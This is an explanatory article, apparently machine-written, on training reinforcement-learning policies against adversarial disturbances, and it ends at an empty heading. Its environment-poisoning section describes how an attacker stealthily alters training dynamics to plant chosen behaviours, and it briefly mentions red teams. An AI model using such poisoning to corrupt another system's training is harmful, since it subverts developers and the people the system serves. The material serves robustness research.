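# Training robust policies against simulated hackers and other adversarial disturbances

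## Policies, disturbances and adversaries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Agents usually learn in a simulator, because trial and error with real machinery is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A policy that does well in an undisturbed simulator can still fail in a world with slippery floors, faulty sensors and people who interfere on purpose. A policy is robust to a class of disturbances if it still performs well under them. Adversarial training is one way to make a policy more robust. During training, a second process, called the adversary, disturbs the agent in ways that exploit its weaknesses, so the agent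 gets practice in situations that ordinary training rarely produces.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

A robot vacuum cleaner's sensors deliver an observation several times a second, consisting of a camera image, a bumper reading and the battery level. The policy turns that observation into an action, here a speed for each wheel. The robot moves and picks up some dust, and the agent receives a reward, perhaps one point for every gram of dust and minus five for hitting a chair leg. Then the next observation arrives. One run, from leaving the dock to returning to it, is an episode.

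The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot, the dust and the furniture are), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A vacuum cleaner never sees the whole state, since there may be dust under the sofa. The *partially observable* version therefore adds an observation function $O(x|s)$, the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses this version as its general model.

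The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a gram of dust picked up a hundred steps from now counts for as much as a little over a third of a gram picked up now. The goal of ordinary training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A policy's nominal performance is the return it obtains when nothing disturbs it.

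An image classifier learns from a fixed collection of examples, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its examples while it trains. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that the training algorithm and even the network's random starting weights affect which states the agent meets. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns early on to avoid the rug, for example, will collect almost no data about rugs. Anyone who changes the robot's surroundings or behaviour therefore also changes the data it learns from.

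### From altered images to altered environments

Data augmentation is an easy way to get more out of a fixed set of training images. A developer with a thousand photographs of cats adds flipped, cropped or darkened copies, all still labelled "cat", which teaches the classifier to ignore lighting and position. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises this idea. An observation $o(x,e)$ depends on a relevant property $x$, such as an object's pose, and an irrelevant one $e$, such as its texture. Training minimises the prediction error averaged over both. If the correct label does not depend on $e$, this averaging pushes the network towards predictions that ignore $e$.

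With a simulator, the developer can vary the simulated scene instead of altering the images it produces. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector purely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough to guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be just one more variation for the network. Later work also randomises the physics, including friction, mass and sensor noise.

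*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes augmentation, which changes an observation after the simulator has produced it, from domain randomisation, which changes the simulator. Darkening a robot vacuum cleaner's camera image doesn't move the dust, and it affects the rest of the episode only if it leads the policy to choose a different action. A slippery floor changes where the robot ends up, and therefore every later observation. There are also no labels to copy from a dry floor to a wet one. The simulator supplies only a reward, so the agent has to find the right wheel speeds for itself.

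### The best average and the best worst case

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the randomised simulator as a set of MDPs, one for each setting of the unknown physical parameters. At the start of an episode the simulator draws one MDP, $M$, from a distribution $\nu$ and does not reveal which. Domain randomisation then seeks

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \nu}\left[V_M^{\pi}\right]$$

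where $V_M^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $M$. In words: find the policy with the best average return over randomly drawn environments.

The best such policy generally needs memory, so that it can infer the type of floor from the first few seconds of wheel slip and adapt. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against the best possible policy for the real world can then stay small. For a finite set of simulated environments, the shortfall grows no faster than roughly the square root of the episode's length, whereas the worst possible shortfall grows in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the real world is one of the simulated environments and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. A robot that can fall down the stairs and be unable to get back up violates the second assumption, and the guarantee fails without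 it.

The alternative objective drops the average:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; J(\pi,\delta)$$

$J(\pi,\delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted disturbances. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return, meaning its expected return under the disturbance in $\Delta$ that hurts it most. The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering in which engineers design controllers for the worst case within stated limits.

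Some invented numbers show how the two objectives part ways. Suppose two vacuum-cleaner policies obtain these returns:

| Policy | Wood | Carpet | Wet tile | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Careful | 66 | 64 | 56 | 62 | 56 |

Domain randomisation selects the fast policy, and max-min selects the careful one. If wet tile appears in only one episode in a hundred, and wood and carpet share the rest, the fast policy averages about 94 and the careful one about 65, so the fast policy looks far better. Max-min still selects the careful policy, because its choice doesn't depend on how often each floor appears. The right objective depends largely on what causes the disturbance, since accidental spills happen with some frequency, while a person who wants the robot to fail can spill water every time.

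In the table, max-min loses 34 points on a wooden floor, and the size of this loss depends on how large the developer makes $\Delta$. Schott and colleagues warn that a very large set forces the policy to prepare for highly unrealistic scenarios. In the limit, it converges to a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability in every state, because no steering command is better than any other if the adversary can rewire the wheels in any way.

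Finding the exact worst case is also infeasible for most realistic problems. Older methods can find it for small problems by letting the disturbance vary independently for each pair of state and action, which splits the problem into parts that can be solved one at a time. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, a second learner often approximates the inner minimum. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, for example, trains the agent and an adversary against each other. If the adversary fails to find the most harmful disturbances, this approach underestimates how bad the worst case is.

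Random noise and a trained opponent also test a policy in different ways. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports results for simulated robots under no disturbance, under random noise added to their actions, and under an adversary trained against each finished policy, with ten random seeds. Policies trained with a single adversary coped relatively well with the random noise. The advantage of the paper's own method, which uses a group of adversaries, appeared against the purpose-trained opponent. Training with adversaries also raised performance with no disturbance. This is encouraging but can't be counted on, because NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists reduced accuracy among the limitations of adversarial training for classifiers.

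### Five choices that define an adversary

The term "adversary" can refer to anything from a flickering pixel to a rival robot. Defining one means choosing what it can alter, what its objective is, what information it has, how much it may do, and whether it learns.

An adversary can falsify the observation before it reaches the policy, or change the action before it reaches the motors. Both attacks only edit a list of numbers, so they work in any simulator. The adversary can also change the state or the transition function, but this requires access to the simulator's internals. The effect of a state change depends on when it happens. If the adversary moves a chair after the robot has chosen its action but before the wheels turn, the robot acts on an outdated observation. If it moves the chair after the step is complete, the robot can observe the new position before choosing its next action.

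An adversary's most direct objective is to minimize the agent's return. A targeted adversary has its own reward for causing a particular outcome, such as a crash. A third kind of objective considers only the current step, and is to make the policy's action differ as much as possible from the one it would otherwise have taken. This takes less compute, but a different action may do little harm, such as turning left instead of right in an empty room.

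An adversary's knowledge of the policy's network ranges from full access to none. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on four Atari games, an adversary with full access used the policy's gradients to calculate which way to change each pixel to make the preferred action less likely. An adversary without access trained a separate policy on the same game and used the disturbances that worked on that policy to attack the original one. The less the adversary knew, the weaker its attacks were, but in most games they still cut the score significantly.

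The budget is the limit on the disturbances, and it may cap their size, frequency or probability. Huang and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at $\epsilon$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the score fell by half or more in many cases, even though a change that small vanishes when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. The form of the cap also matters. The adversary did the most damage when it could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels instead of spreading it over all of them. In Pong, the most effective attack under that budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

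Some adversaries solve a new optimisation problem for every observation. The simplest takes a single optimisation step, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. Others are policies trained in advance with reinforcement learning. These take a lot of computation to train but little to run, and they can work without access to the agent's internals. They can also plan, so an adversarial policy can nudge the vacuum cleaner towards the stairs over twenty steps, whereas a one-step attack makes it swerve immediately.

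### Hats and boxes

A white-hat hacker breaks into a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses, while a black-hat hacker does so with malice or for gain. The terms come from the hats worn by heroes and villains in old Western films. ACARA, Australia's curriculum authority, advises teachers that a hacker does not necessarily have malicious intent.

The terms also apply to disturbances. An adversary chooses a black-hat disturbance to harm the agent's performance or the people it serves. A white-hat disturbance has a benign aim. It may be a limited test that leaves the task achievable, or a helpful override, as when someone takes the controls to keep the vacuum cleaner off the stairs. Calling an override white-hat stretches the term, since in security a white hat probes and reports. In a simulation, the developer means well in either case, so whether a disturbance is black-hat or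 white-hat depends on what the adversary is built to achieve within the episode. A white-hat adversary can be built to maximise regret, the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the agent obtains there, because making the task impossible would leave no such gap.

The terms white-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

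Hackers with any intent can have any level of access. A thief who steals a network's weights and searches them for failures is a black hat with white-box access, while a hired tester who tries only the public interface is a white hat with black-box access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's use of "red teams", testers who try to misuse a model while avoiding actual harm. These white hats may receive full knowledge of the model's defences, which is more than most criminals could obtain, to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might invest.

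### Environment poisoning

The developer controls a simulated adversary, sets its budget, records what it does and can switch it off. Its disturbances represent problems that the policy may face in use. Environment poisoning, by contrast, is a real attack on training, in which an attacker secretly alters the training environment so that the agent learns what the attacker wants.

*Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds and studies such an attack. The attacker picks target states and the action it wants the victim to take in each. It then repeatedly makes a small change to the environment's dynamics, lets the victim train for a while and inspects the resulting policy, until the victim takes the desired action in every target state. A cost function penalises both the victim's distance from the target behaviour and the altered environment's distance from the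 natural one, so the attacker learns to succeed with small changes that are hard to notice. When the attacker cannot see the victim's policy, it trains a stand-in to imitate the victim's observed behaviour and uses that to plan the attack.

The victim in this attack learns correctly, but it maximises its reward in an environment that the attacker has altered. Adversarial training offers no obvious protection, because the max-min objective assumes that the developer controls the simulator and the set of permitted disturbances. The mathematics is the same whether the aim is sabotage or instruction, and Xu and colleagues note that a teacher could use the same procedure to guide a learner to a desired behaviour by adjusting its surroundings.

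## How an adversary produces training data

Like environment poisoning, adversarial training proceeds in rounds, but here the developer runs both sides.

### The training loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) set out the loop in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a title that researchers usually shorten to RARL. In outline:

```
start the agent and the adversary with random weights
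repeat until training ends:
    repeat N_agent times:            # adversary frozen
        run episodes: the agent acts, the adversary disturbs
        update the agent to raise its return
    repeat N_adversary times:        # agent frozen
        run new episodes with the updated agent
        update the adversary to lower the agent's return
keep the agent
```

At each step of an episode, the agent and the adversary both observe the state $s_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the adversary chooses a disturbance $d_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The agent then receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes the game zero-sum.

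The augmented data arise in the two lines that run episodes. Every step leaves a record of the state, the action, the disturbance and the reward. The agent's update uses only $(s_t, a_t, r_t)$, so from the agent's side the adversary is just part of a harder environment. The adversary's update uses $(s_t, d_t, -r_t)$. The probability of a given episode $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\nu(d_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,d_t)$$

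where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary's policy and $T$ is the simulator's transition function. Training changes both $\pi$ and $\nu$, so the distribution of the data keeps moving. Suppose an adversary learns to nudge a robot vacuum cleaner into chair legs. Once the agent steers well clear of chairs, those nudges cost it nothing, and the adversary's next updates favour something else, perhaps the stairs. A flipped photograph of a cat is as useful on the last day of training as on the first, but a record of a nudge towards a chair leg goes out of date.

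Earlier methods for training against falsified observations alternated between optimising the policy and optimising the adversary. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the need to optimise the two separately limited these methods to on-policy algorithms, which learn only from episodes that the current policy has generated. The methods also used twice the usual number of training steps.

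Pinto and colleagues compare the adversary's role to hard-example mining, which trains a classifier on the examples that are hardest for it to classify. Their stated objective is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. EPOpt, an earlier method, optimizes this objective by running many episodes under varied physics and learning only from the worst ones, so with $\alpha$ at 10% it would discard nine episodes in ten. An adversary steers the simulator towards bad episodes directly, and the limit on its force takes the role of $\alpha$. Allowing more force produces worse episodes, but too much makes learning unstable.

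### Scripts, gradients and learned adversaries

The adversary in RARL is a learned policy, but the part of the algorithm that runs episodes would work with any source of disturbances. A developer could use a fixed script, such as a push every five seconds, or random noise. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) use random noise as a baseline. It adds a new random error to certain sensor readings at every step, plus a bias that stays constant for the whole episode. Noise takes almost no computation to produce, but it doesn't depend on the agent, so it doesn't get better at targeting the agent's weaknesses as training continues.

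A gradient attack calculates the disturbance from the agent's own network, as in the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues. It needs no training and keeps up with the agent automatically, since each calculation can use the agent's current weights. A learned adversary keeps up only as often as the developer retrains it. Schott and colleagues compare the costs in terms of forward passes, which compute a network's output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient and take about twice as long:

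| Source | Cost before use | Cost of each disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | None | One forward and one backward pass |
| Iterative gradient attack | None | Several of each |
| Learned adversary | Training a whole policy | One forward pass |

The extra training can produce a much stronger attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the same limit on how far each attack could falsify an observation. An ordinary agent scored 3,167 undisturbed, 2,101 under random noise, 1,410 under a gradient attack that maximises the change in the agent's action, and 636 under a learned adversary. However, a learned adversary is not always the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, one agent scored 2,709 under the learned adversary but 2,170 under another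 attack.

The source of the disturbances also matters for training. In the same Hopper comparison, an agent that had trained against an earlier gradient attack scored 291 under the learned adversary, less than half the score of the agent with no adversarial training. Alternately training the agent and a learned adversary raised the score to 976, and to 1,224 when the agent's network also had memory. A network with memory but no adversarial training scored 784, so memory accounts for part of the gain.

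### Forces on five simulated bodies

Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference amounts to a force at the foot that opposes its motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen forces might therefore also withstand errors in the simulator's values for friction or mass, even if the developer never varies either in training.

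They tested this on five bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The developers chose where the adversary could push, and the adversary learned when and in which direction. The table shows the undisturbed return of the best policy from each method, with its standard deviation:

| Body | Where the adversary pushed | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
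| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Both methods used the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, and small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Training lasted 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for the other bodies. Because results on tasks such as Walker2D depend heavily on the random starting weights, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. RARL's average return without disturbances was higher on all four of the harder tasks, and its results on Hopper also varied much less from run to run. RARL's best policy was better than the other method's best on HalfCheetah and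 Walker2D, but very slightly worse on Swimmer and Hopper.

For the main test, the researchers trained policies at the standard mass and friction, then varied the pendulum's mass and both the torso mass and friction of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. They left out Swimmer because mass hardly affects it and friction is irrelevant. As friction moved away from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their return, while the RARL policies lost less. The RARL policies also generalised better to changes in mass. When mass and friction changed together, RARL did better for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah. These results are stronger evidence than a test against more pushes would be, because the adversary had never changed mass or friction. The RARL policies also did better against new adversaries trained to defeat each finished policy, but those adversaries resembled the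 ones from training. All of these tests took place in simulation.

The learned pushes were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster and risk running off its track. A push the other way would have been less harmful, because the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

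Pinto and colleagues used a learned adversary because an agent can overfit to a fixed one. Schott and colleagues also note that as the agent changes, it reaches states that a fixed adversary never encountered in training, where the adversary may behave erratically.

### Why the loop can cycle or diverge

Retraining the adversary can cause it and the agent to cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an adversary can push a walking robot from the left or the right, and currently pushes from the left. The agent learns to lean left. The adversary then learns to push from the right. The agent learns to lean right and forgets how to lean left, so the adversary switches back. Each side improves against its current opponent, but the agent may be no more robust after a hundred rounds than after two. Schott and colleagues warn that this oscillation can occur when the agent trains too long against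 one frozen adversary. But if the adversary changes too quickly, the agent has no steady problem to learn from. Developers typically give the adversary more updates per round than the agent.

An adversarial training loop can also fail outright. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an ordinary Hopper agent scored about 3,168 undisturbed, while two adversarially trained versions, labelled 50% and 100%, scored 174 and 6. On Walker2D the ordinary agent scored about 4,620 and the two versions −11 and −113. The adversarially trained agents also failed under every attack in the comparison, so they had not traded nominal performance for robustness.

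Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) analyse how this can happen in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They study a system simple enough for exact calculation, the linear-quadratic case. In one dimension, the state $x_t$ might be how far a pole leans, and it changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's control and $w_t$ is the adversary's disturbance. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, the total over time of

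$$Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$$

The first term penalises leaning, the second charges the agent for its effort, and the third charges the adversary for its own. Each side uses a linear rule, $u_t = -K x_t$ and $w_t = -L x_t$, so learning means adjusting the two numbers $K$ and $L$. Substituting the rules gives

$$x_{t+1} = (A - BK - CL)\,x_t$$

If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, the lean shrinks at every step and the system is stable. Beyond those limits, the lean grows without bound.

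A policy that is stable when nothing disturbs it can be a bad starting point. One example uses $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$ and $C = -0.15$. With $K = -4.6$ and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the policy is stable. Training the adversary while the agent is frozen pushes $L$ steadily upwards, and once $L$ passes about 2.5, the factor exceeds 1 and the pole falls. The adversary keeps increasing $L$ because there is no best value at which to stop.

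With $K = -6.6$, the agent withstands the adversary's best reply, which is $L = -2.56$ and leaves the factor at about −0.65. But if the developer then freezes this adversary and trains the agent for long enough, the agent itself destabilises the system. The third term of the cost credits the agent for the adversary's effort, which grows with the lean, so against this adversary the agent can lower its computed cost by letting the pole lean further. RARL as Pinto and colleagues ran it caps the adversary's force instead of penalising it, so the failure need not take this form there, but the best reply to one frozen adversary can still be a terrible policy.

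Zhang and colleagues also prove convergence for a version of the loop in which an inner loop trains the adversary all the way to its best reply for each small update of the agent. The starting policy must be robustly stabilising, which roughly means that it keeps the system stable even under the adversary's best reply. If the steps are small enough, every later policy is also robustly stabilising, and the agent converges to the optimal robust policy with an error roughly proportional to one over the number of updates. If the starting policy isn't robustly stabilising, the developer can repair it by reducing its H-infinity norm, a measure from robust control of how strongly a system amplifies the worst disturbance. When applied to the failed starting policy $K = -4.6$, this repair let even a loop with one update per side converge.

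The proof covers linear systems, and Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear ones, such as walking robots, to future work. The examples also assume exact gradients, which a real learner has to estimate from noisy episodes. Alternating updates can fail even on a problem with two adjustable numbers, so they may not converge for two neural networks trained on a nonlinear system.

### Who trains first, and against whom

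Pinto and colleagues started both sides from scratch. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) compare that order with two others in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent steers a simple simulated robot to a goal, while the adversary alters the steering commands to bring the robot to a different goal. They tried three orders:

- Both sides start untrained and learn together.
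- The adversary has already trained and stays fixed, while a new agent learns from scratch under attack.
- Both sides have already trained, and the agent continues to learn while the fixed adversary attacks it.

Only the last order made the agent robust. Before this extra training, the adversary brought the robot to the wrong goal 10.8 times per episode of 1,000 steps, and the robot reached its own goal about once. After the training, the robot reached the wrong goal 6.0 times and its own goal 5.7 times. Without an attack, it reached its own goal 9.4 times per episode after the training, down from 11.5 before.

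The results behind these averages varied by random seed. Three of the five agents became robust and remained so when Lee and colleagues trained new adversaries against them, so a fixed adversary does not always lead to overfitting. The other two agents stayed vulnerable. Lee and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too strong for those agents to learn anything from the resulting episodes, and they suggest starting with weak attacks and strengthening them on a schedule. Overly strong attacks could also explain why the training orders that start with an untrained agent failed, since such an agent rarely reaches its goal while an adversary is steering it and so has few successes to learn from. Pinto and colleagues' untrained agents did learn, but their adversary could only push at chosen points and also started untrained. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these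 differences mattered.

Quick and colleagues compared three other schedules on a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The controller turns the upstream turbine slightly out of the wind so that its wake misses the turbine behind it. The adversary falsifies sensor readings. It can shift the measured wind direction by up to 10 degrees, for example, but each error can change by only a tenth of its limit per step. In the "arms race" schedule, each new controller or adversary trains only against its latest opponent. In the second, the controller trains against all earlier adversaries and the random noise. In the third, called self-play, the controller and adversary learn at the same time.

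In the final cross-comparison, even the worst result for the best arms-race controller was about 8% more power than a farm that doesn't steer its wakes. The worst results of the other controllers, including one trained on random noise, were losses of 32% and 39%. But the controllers did not improve steadily during the arms race. The one from round 6 could no longer cope with random noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer run the farm with accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues think that probably none of the three schedules would ever converge. They picked each schedule's best controller by its average result against all the adversaries from that schedule. A developer who kept the last controller instead might have fared much worse. The ranking of the schedules is less certain, because self-play collected its data from one simulator while the others used six in parallel.

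### Recent attempts to steady the loop

The plain alternating loop is still used, for example in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which applies it to small unmanned aircraft. Much of the newer research on the method tries to stop the adversary from spoiling the training data. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that when a system is hard to balance, learning to knock it over is easier than learning to keep it up. The adversary then gets ahead, and the agent's episodes fill up with falls. To prevent this, the researchers train the adversary under a constraint meant to keep the system stable.

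*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows the problem in the data themselves. They sampled 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker under ordinary RARL and found many states in which the torso was low, tilted and barely moving. A robot that is already on the floor learns little from another push. Their method, RACER, therefore changes the adversary's reward to

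$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\left(r_{\text{agent}} + R(s)\right)$$

where $R(s)$ is a risk score that rises when, say, the torso drops below a set height. Risky states now cost the adversary reward, which discourages it from keeping the walker on the floor. With this change, the sampled states clustered around steady running. When Wu and colleagues did the opposite and strengthened the attacks in risky states, training became unstable and the final returns fell.

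RACER also changes the critics, the networks that estimate future return and guide the agent's updates. Its learning algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating return. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, so the lower one becomes far too low. RACER adds a penalty for this difference, scaled to the typical size of the estimates. *UACER* (2025) addresses the same instability by using a larger group of critics and combining their estimates according to how uncertain those estimates are.

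Wu and colleagues tested RACER by freezing each finished agent and training a new adversary against it. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but with only five seeds the spreads are wide. It scored 300 ± 47 on Walker-Run, against 258 ± 50 for RARL, and 190 ± 191 on Hopper-Stand, against 153 ± 112. On Cheetah-Run it scored 310 ± 27, compared with 268 ± 52 for RARL and 293 ± 42 for the best rival method. On Cartpole-Balance, RACER and RARL both scored about 498. Another reason for caution comes from a separate test of the disagreement penalty, which measured returns under changed physics. Penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 beat having no penalty on all four tasks, but a weight of 0.001 did worse than no penalty on all four. Wu and colleagues treat this as a matter of tuning, but with so few seeds it could equally be chance.

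## Taking over the agent's actions

Pinto and colleagues used adversaries that pushed on a robot's body but did not interfere with its motor commands. A hacker who breaks into the link between the policy and the motors can change those commands. The vacuum cleaner could then drive down the stairs even if its policy observed the floor correctly and chose the right wheel speeds.

### Replacing a command or bending it

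Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, formalised two ways of corrupting an action. In both, the agent chooses an action $a$, the adversary chooses an action $\bar a$ from the same range, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's budget. In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action sometimes replaces the agent's:

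$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ \bar a & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

In the noisy model, the motors always receive a blend of the two:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

Suppose a steering command runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The agent commands 0.5, the adversary commands −1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The noisy model executes $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.35$. The probabilistic model executes 0.5 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise. The average command is 0.35 in both models, but under the noisy model the robot always steers a little too weakly, and no command is ever off by more than 0.2. Under the probabilistic model, it usually steers exactly as the agent intended but occasionally swerves hard left.

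Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to abrupt interruptions, such as someone suddenly pushing the robot. The noisy model is closer to a constant interfering force, such as the effect of a wrong mass in the simulator. A robot heavier than its simulated version responds to each command as if something were pushing back.

Neither model quite describes a hacker who takes control of the agent and keeps it. In the probabilistic model, control is drawn independently at each step, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the chance that the adversary controls any given three steps in a row is one in a thousand. A developer worried about long takeovers would have to change the model so that a single takeover lasts many steps. Neither formula requires $\bar a$ to be harmful, although the adversary in this work is built to minimise the agent's return.

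### How the best policy changes

In the probabilistic model, the value of a state under best play splits into two parts:

$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\,\max_{a}\, q(s,a) + \alpha\,\min_{\bar a}\, q(s,\bar a)$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the reward for executing $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent's action appears only in the first term, so the agent can choose the action with the highest $q$ and has no reason to randomise. The adversary still influences that choice, because the value of the next state includes the risk of later takeovers. A vacuum cleaner that follows the best policy would therefore keep further from the stairs than usual, since one bad command near the edge does more harm than one in the middle of the room.

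In the noisy model, the best policy may have to be random. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state game in which the reward is the square of the executed command, which must lie between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if the agent always commands 1, the adversary always answers −1, so the executed command is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, an adversary that has to act without seeing the result cannot tell which direction would lower the reward. Its best choice is 0, which gives the agent a reward of 0.81.

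For problems with finitely many states, training under the probabilistic model provably converges. Each round trains the agent to its best reply to the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its own best one-step reply. This multiplies the gap between the current value and the optimal one by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$ the gap shrinks by at least 1% per round. The proof assumes exact calculation, and Tessler and colleagues describe their neural-network version as a heuristic. The heuristic is rougher for the noisy model, because the networks they train are deterministic policies.

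Both models are convenient in practice because the developer chooses only $\alpha$. Older methods for robust control usually require a list of possible masses or friction values, or a distribution over them. In the probabilistic model, $\alpha$ implicitly defines the set of possible environments as every mixture of the normal dynamics with those that some other policy would produce. This also limits the model, because the set includes only faults that some sequence of altered commands could imitate.

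### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, as both the starting point and the baseline. Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, the one-legged robot. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, with five random seeds per configuration. They then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with no adversary but with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic model worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model's results showed no clear pattern and could change radically with slight changes in its settings.

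They then applied the Hopper settings to other MuJoCo bodies without further tuning, with $\alpha = 0.1$ for both models. The tests changed the body's mass and replaced some of the agent's commands with random ones. In most cases both models beat ordinary DDPG, even when nothing disturbed the robot. Because the replacements were random, these results are better evidence of tolerance to faults than of resistance to a hacker.

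The probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum, where the agent must balance a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all.

In another experiment, the agent acted alone while it gathered data, and the adversary was used only to calculate the updates. For the noisy model, most of the improvement remained, and letting the adversary interfere during data collection added only a little stability. For the probabilistic model, the improvement required both the altered updates and the altered data. Agents trained under the probabilistic model also beat the baseline without any exploration noise, the random variation that DDPG normally adds to actions to help the agent discover new situations. An occasional wrong command probably takes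 the robot somewhere it would not otherwise go, whereas a command that is always 10% off changes its route much less.

Giving the adversary more updates than the agent lowered performance. In theory, it should not matter which side gets more training, because the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference in the probabilistic model. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so the agent also received fewer updates, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a stronger adversary from that of a less trained agent.

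### Attacks computed from the policy's gradients

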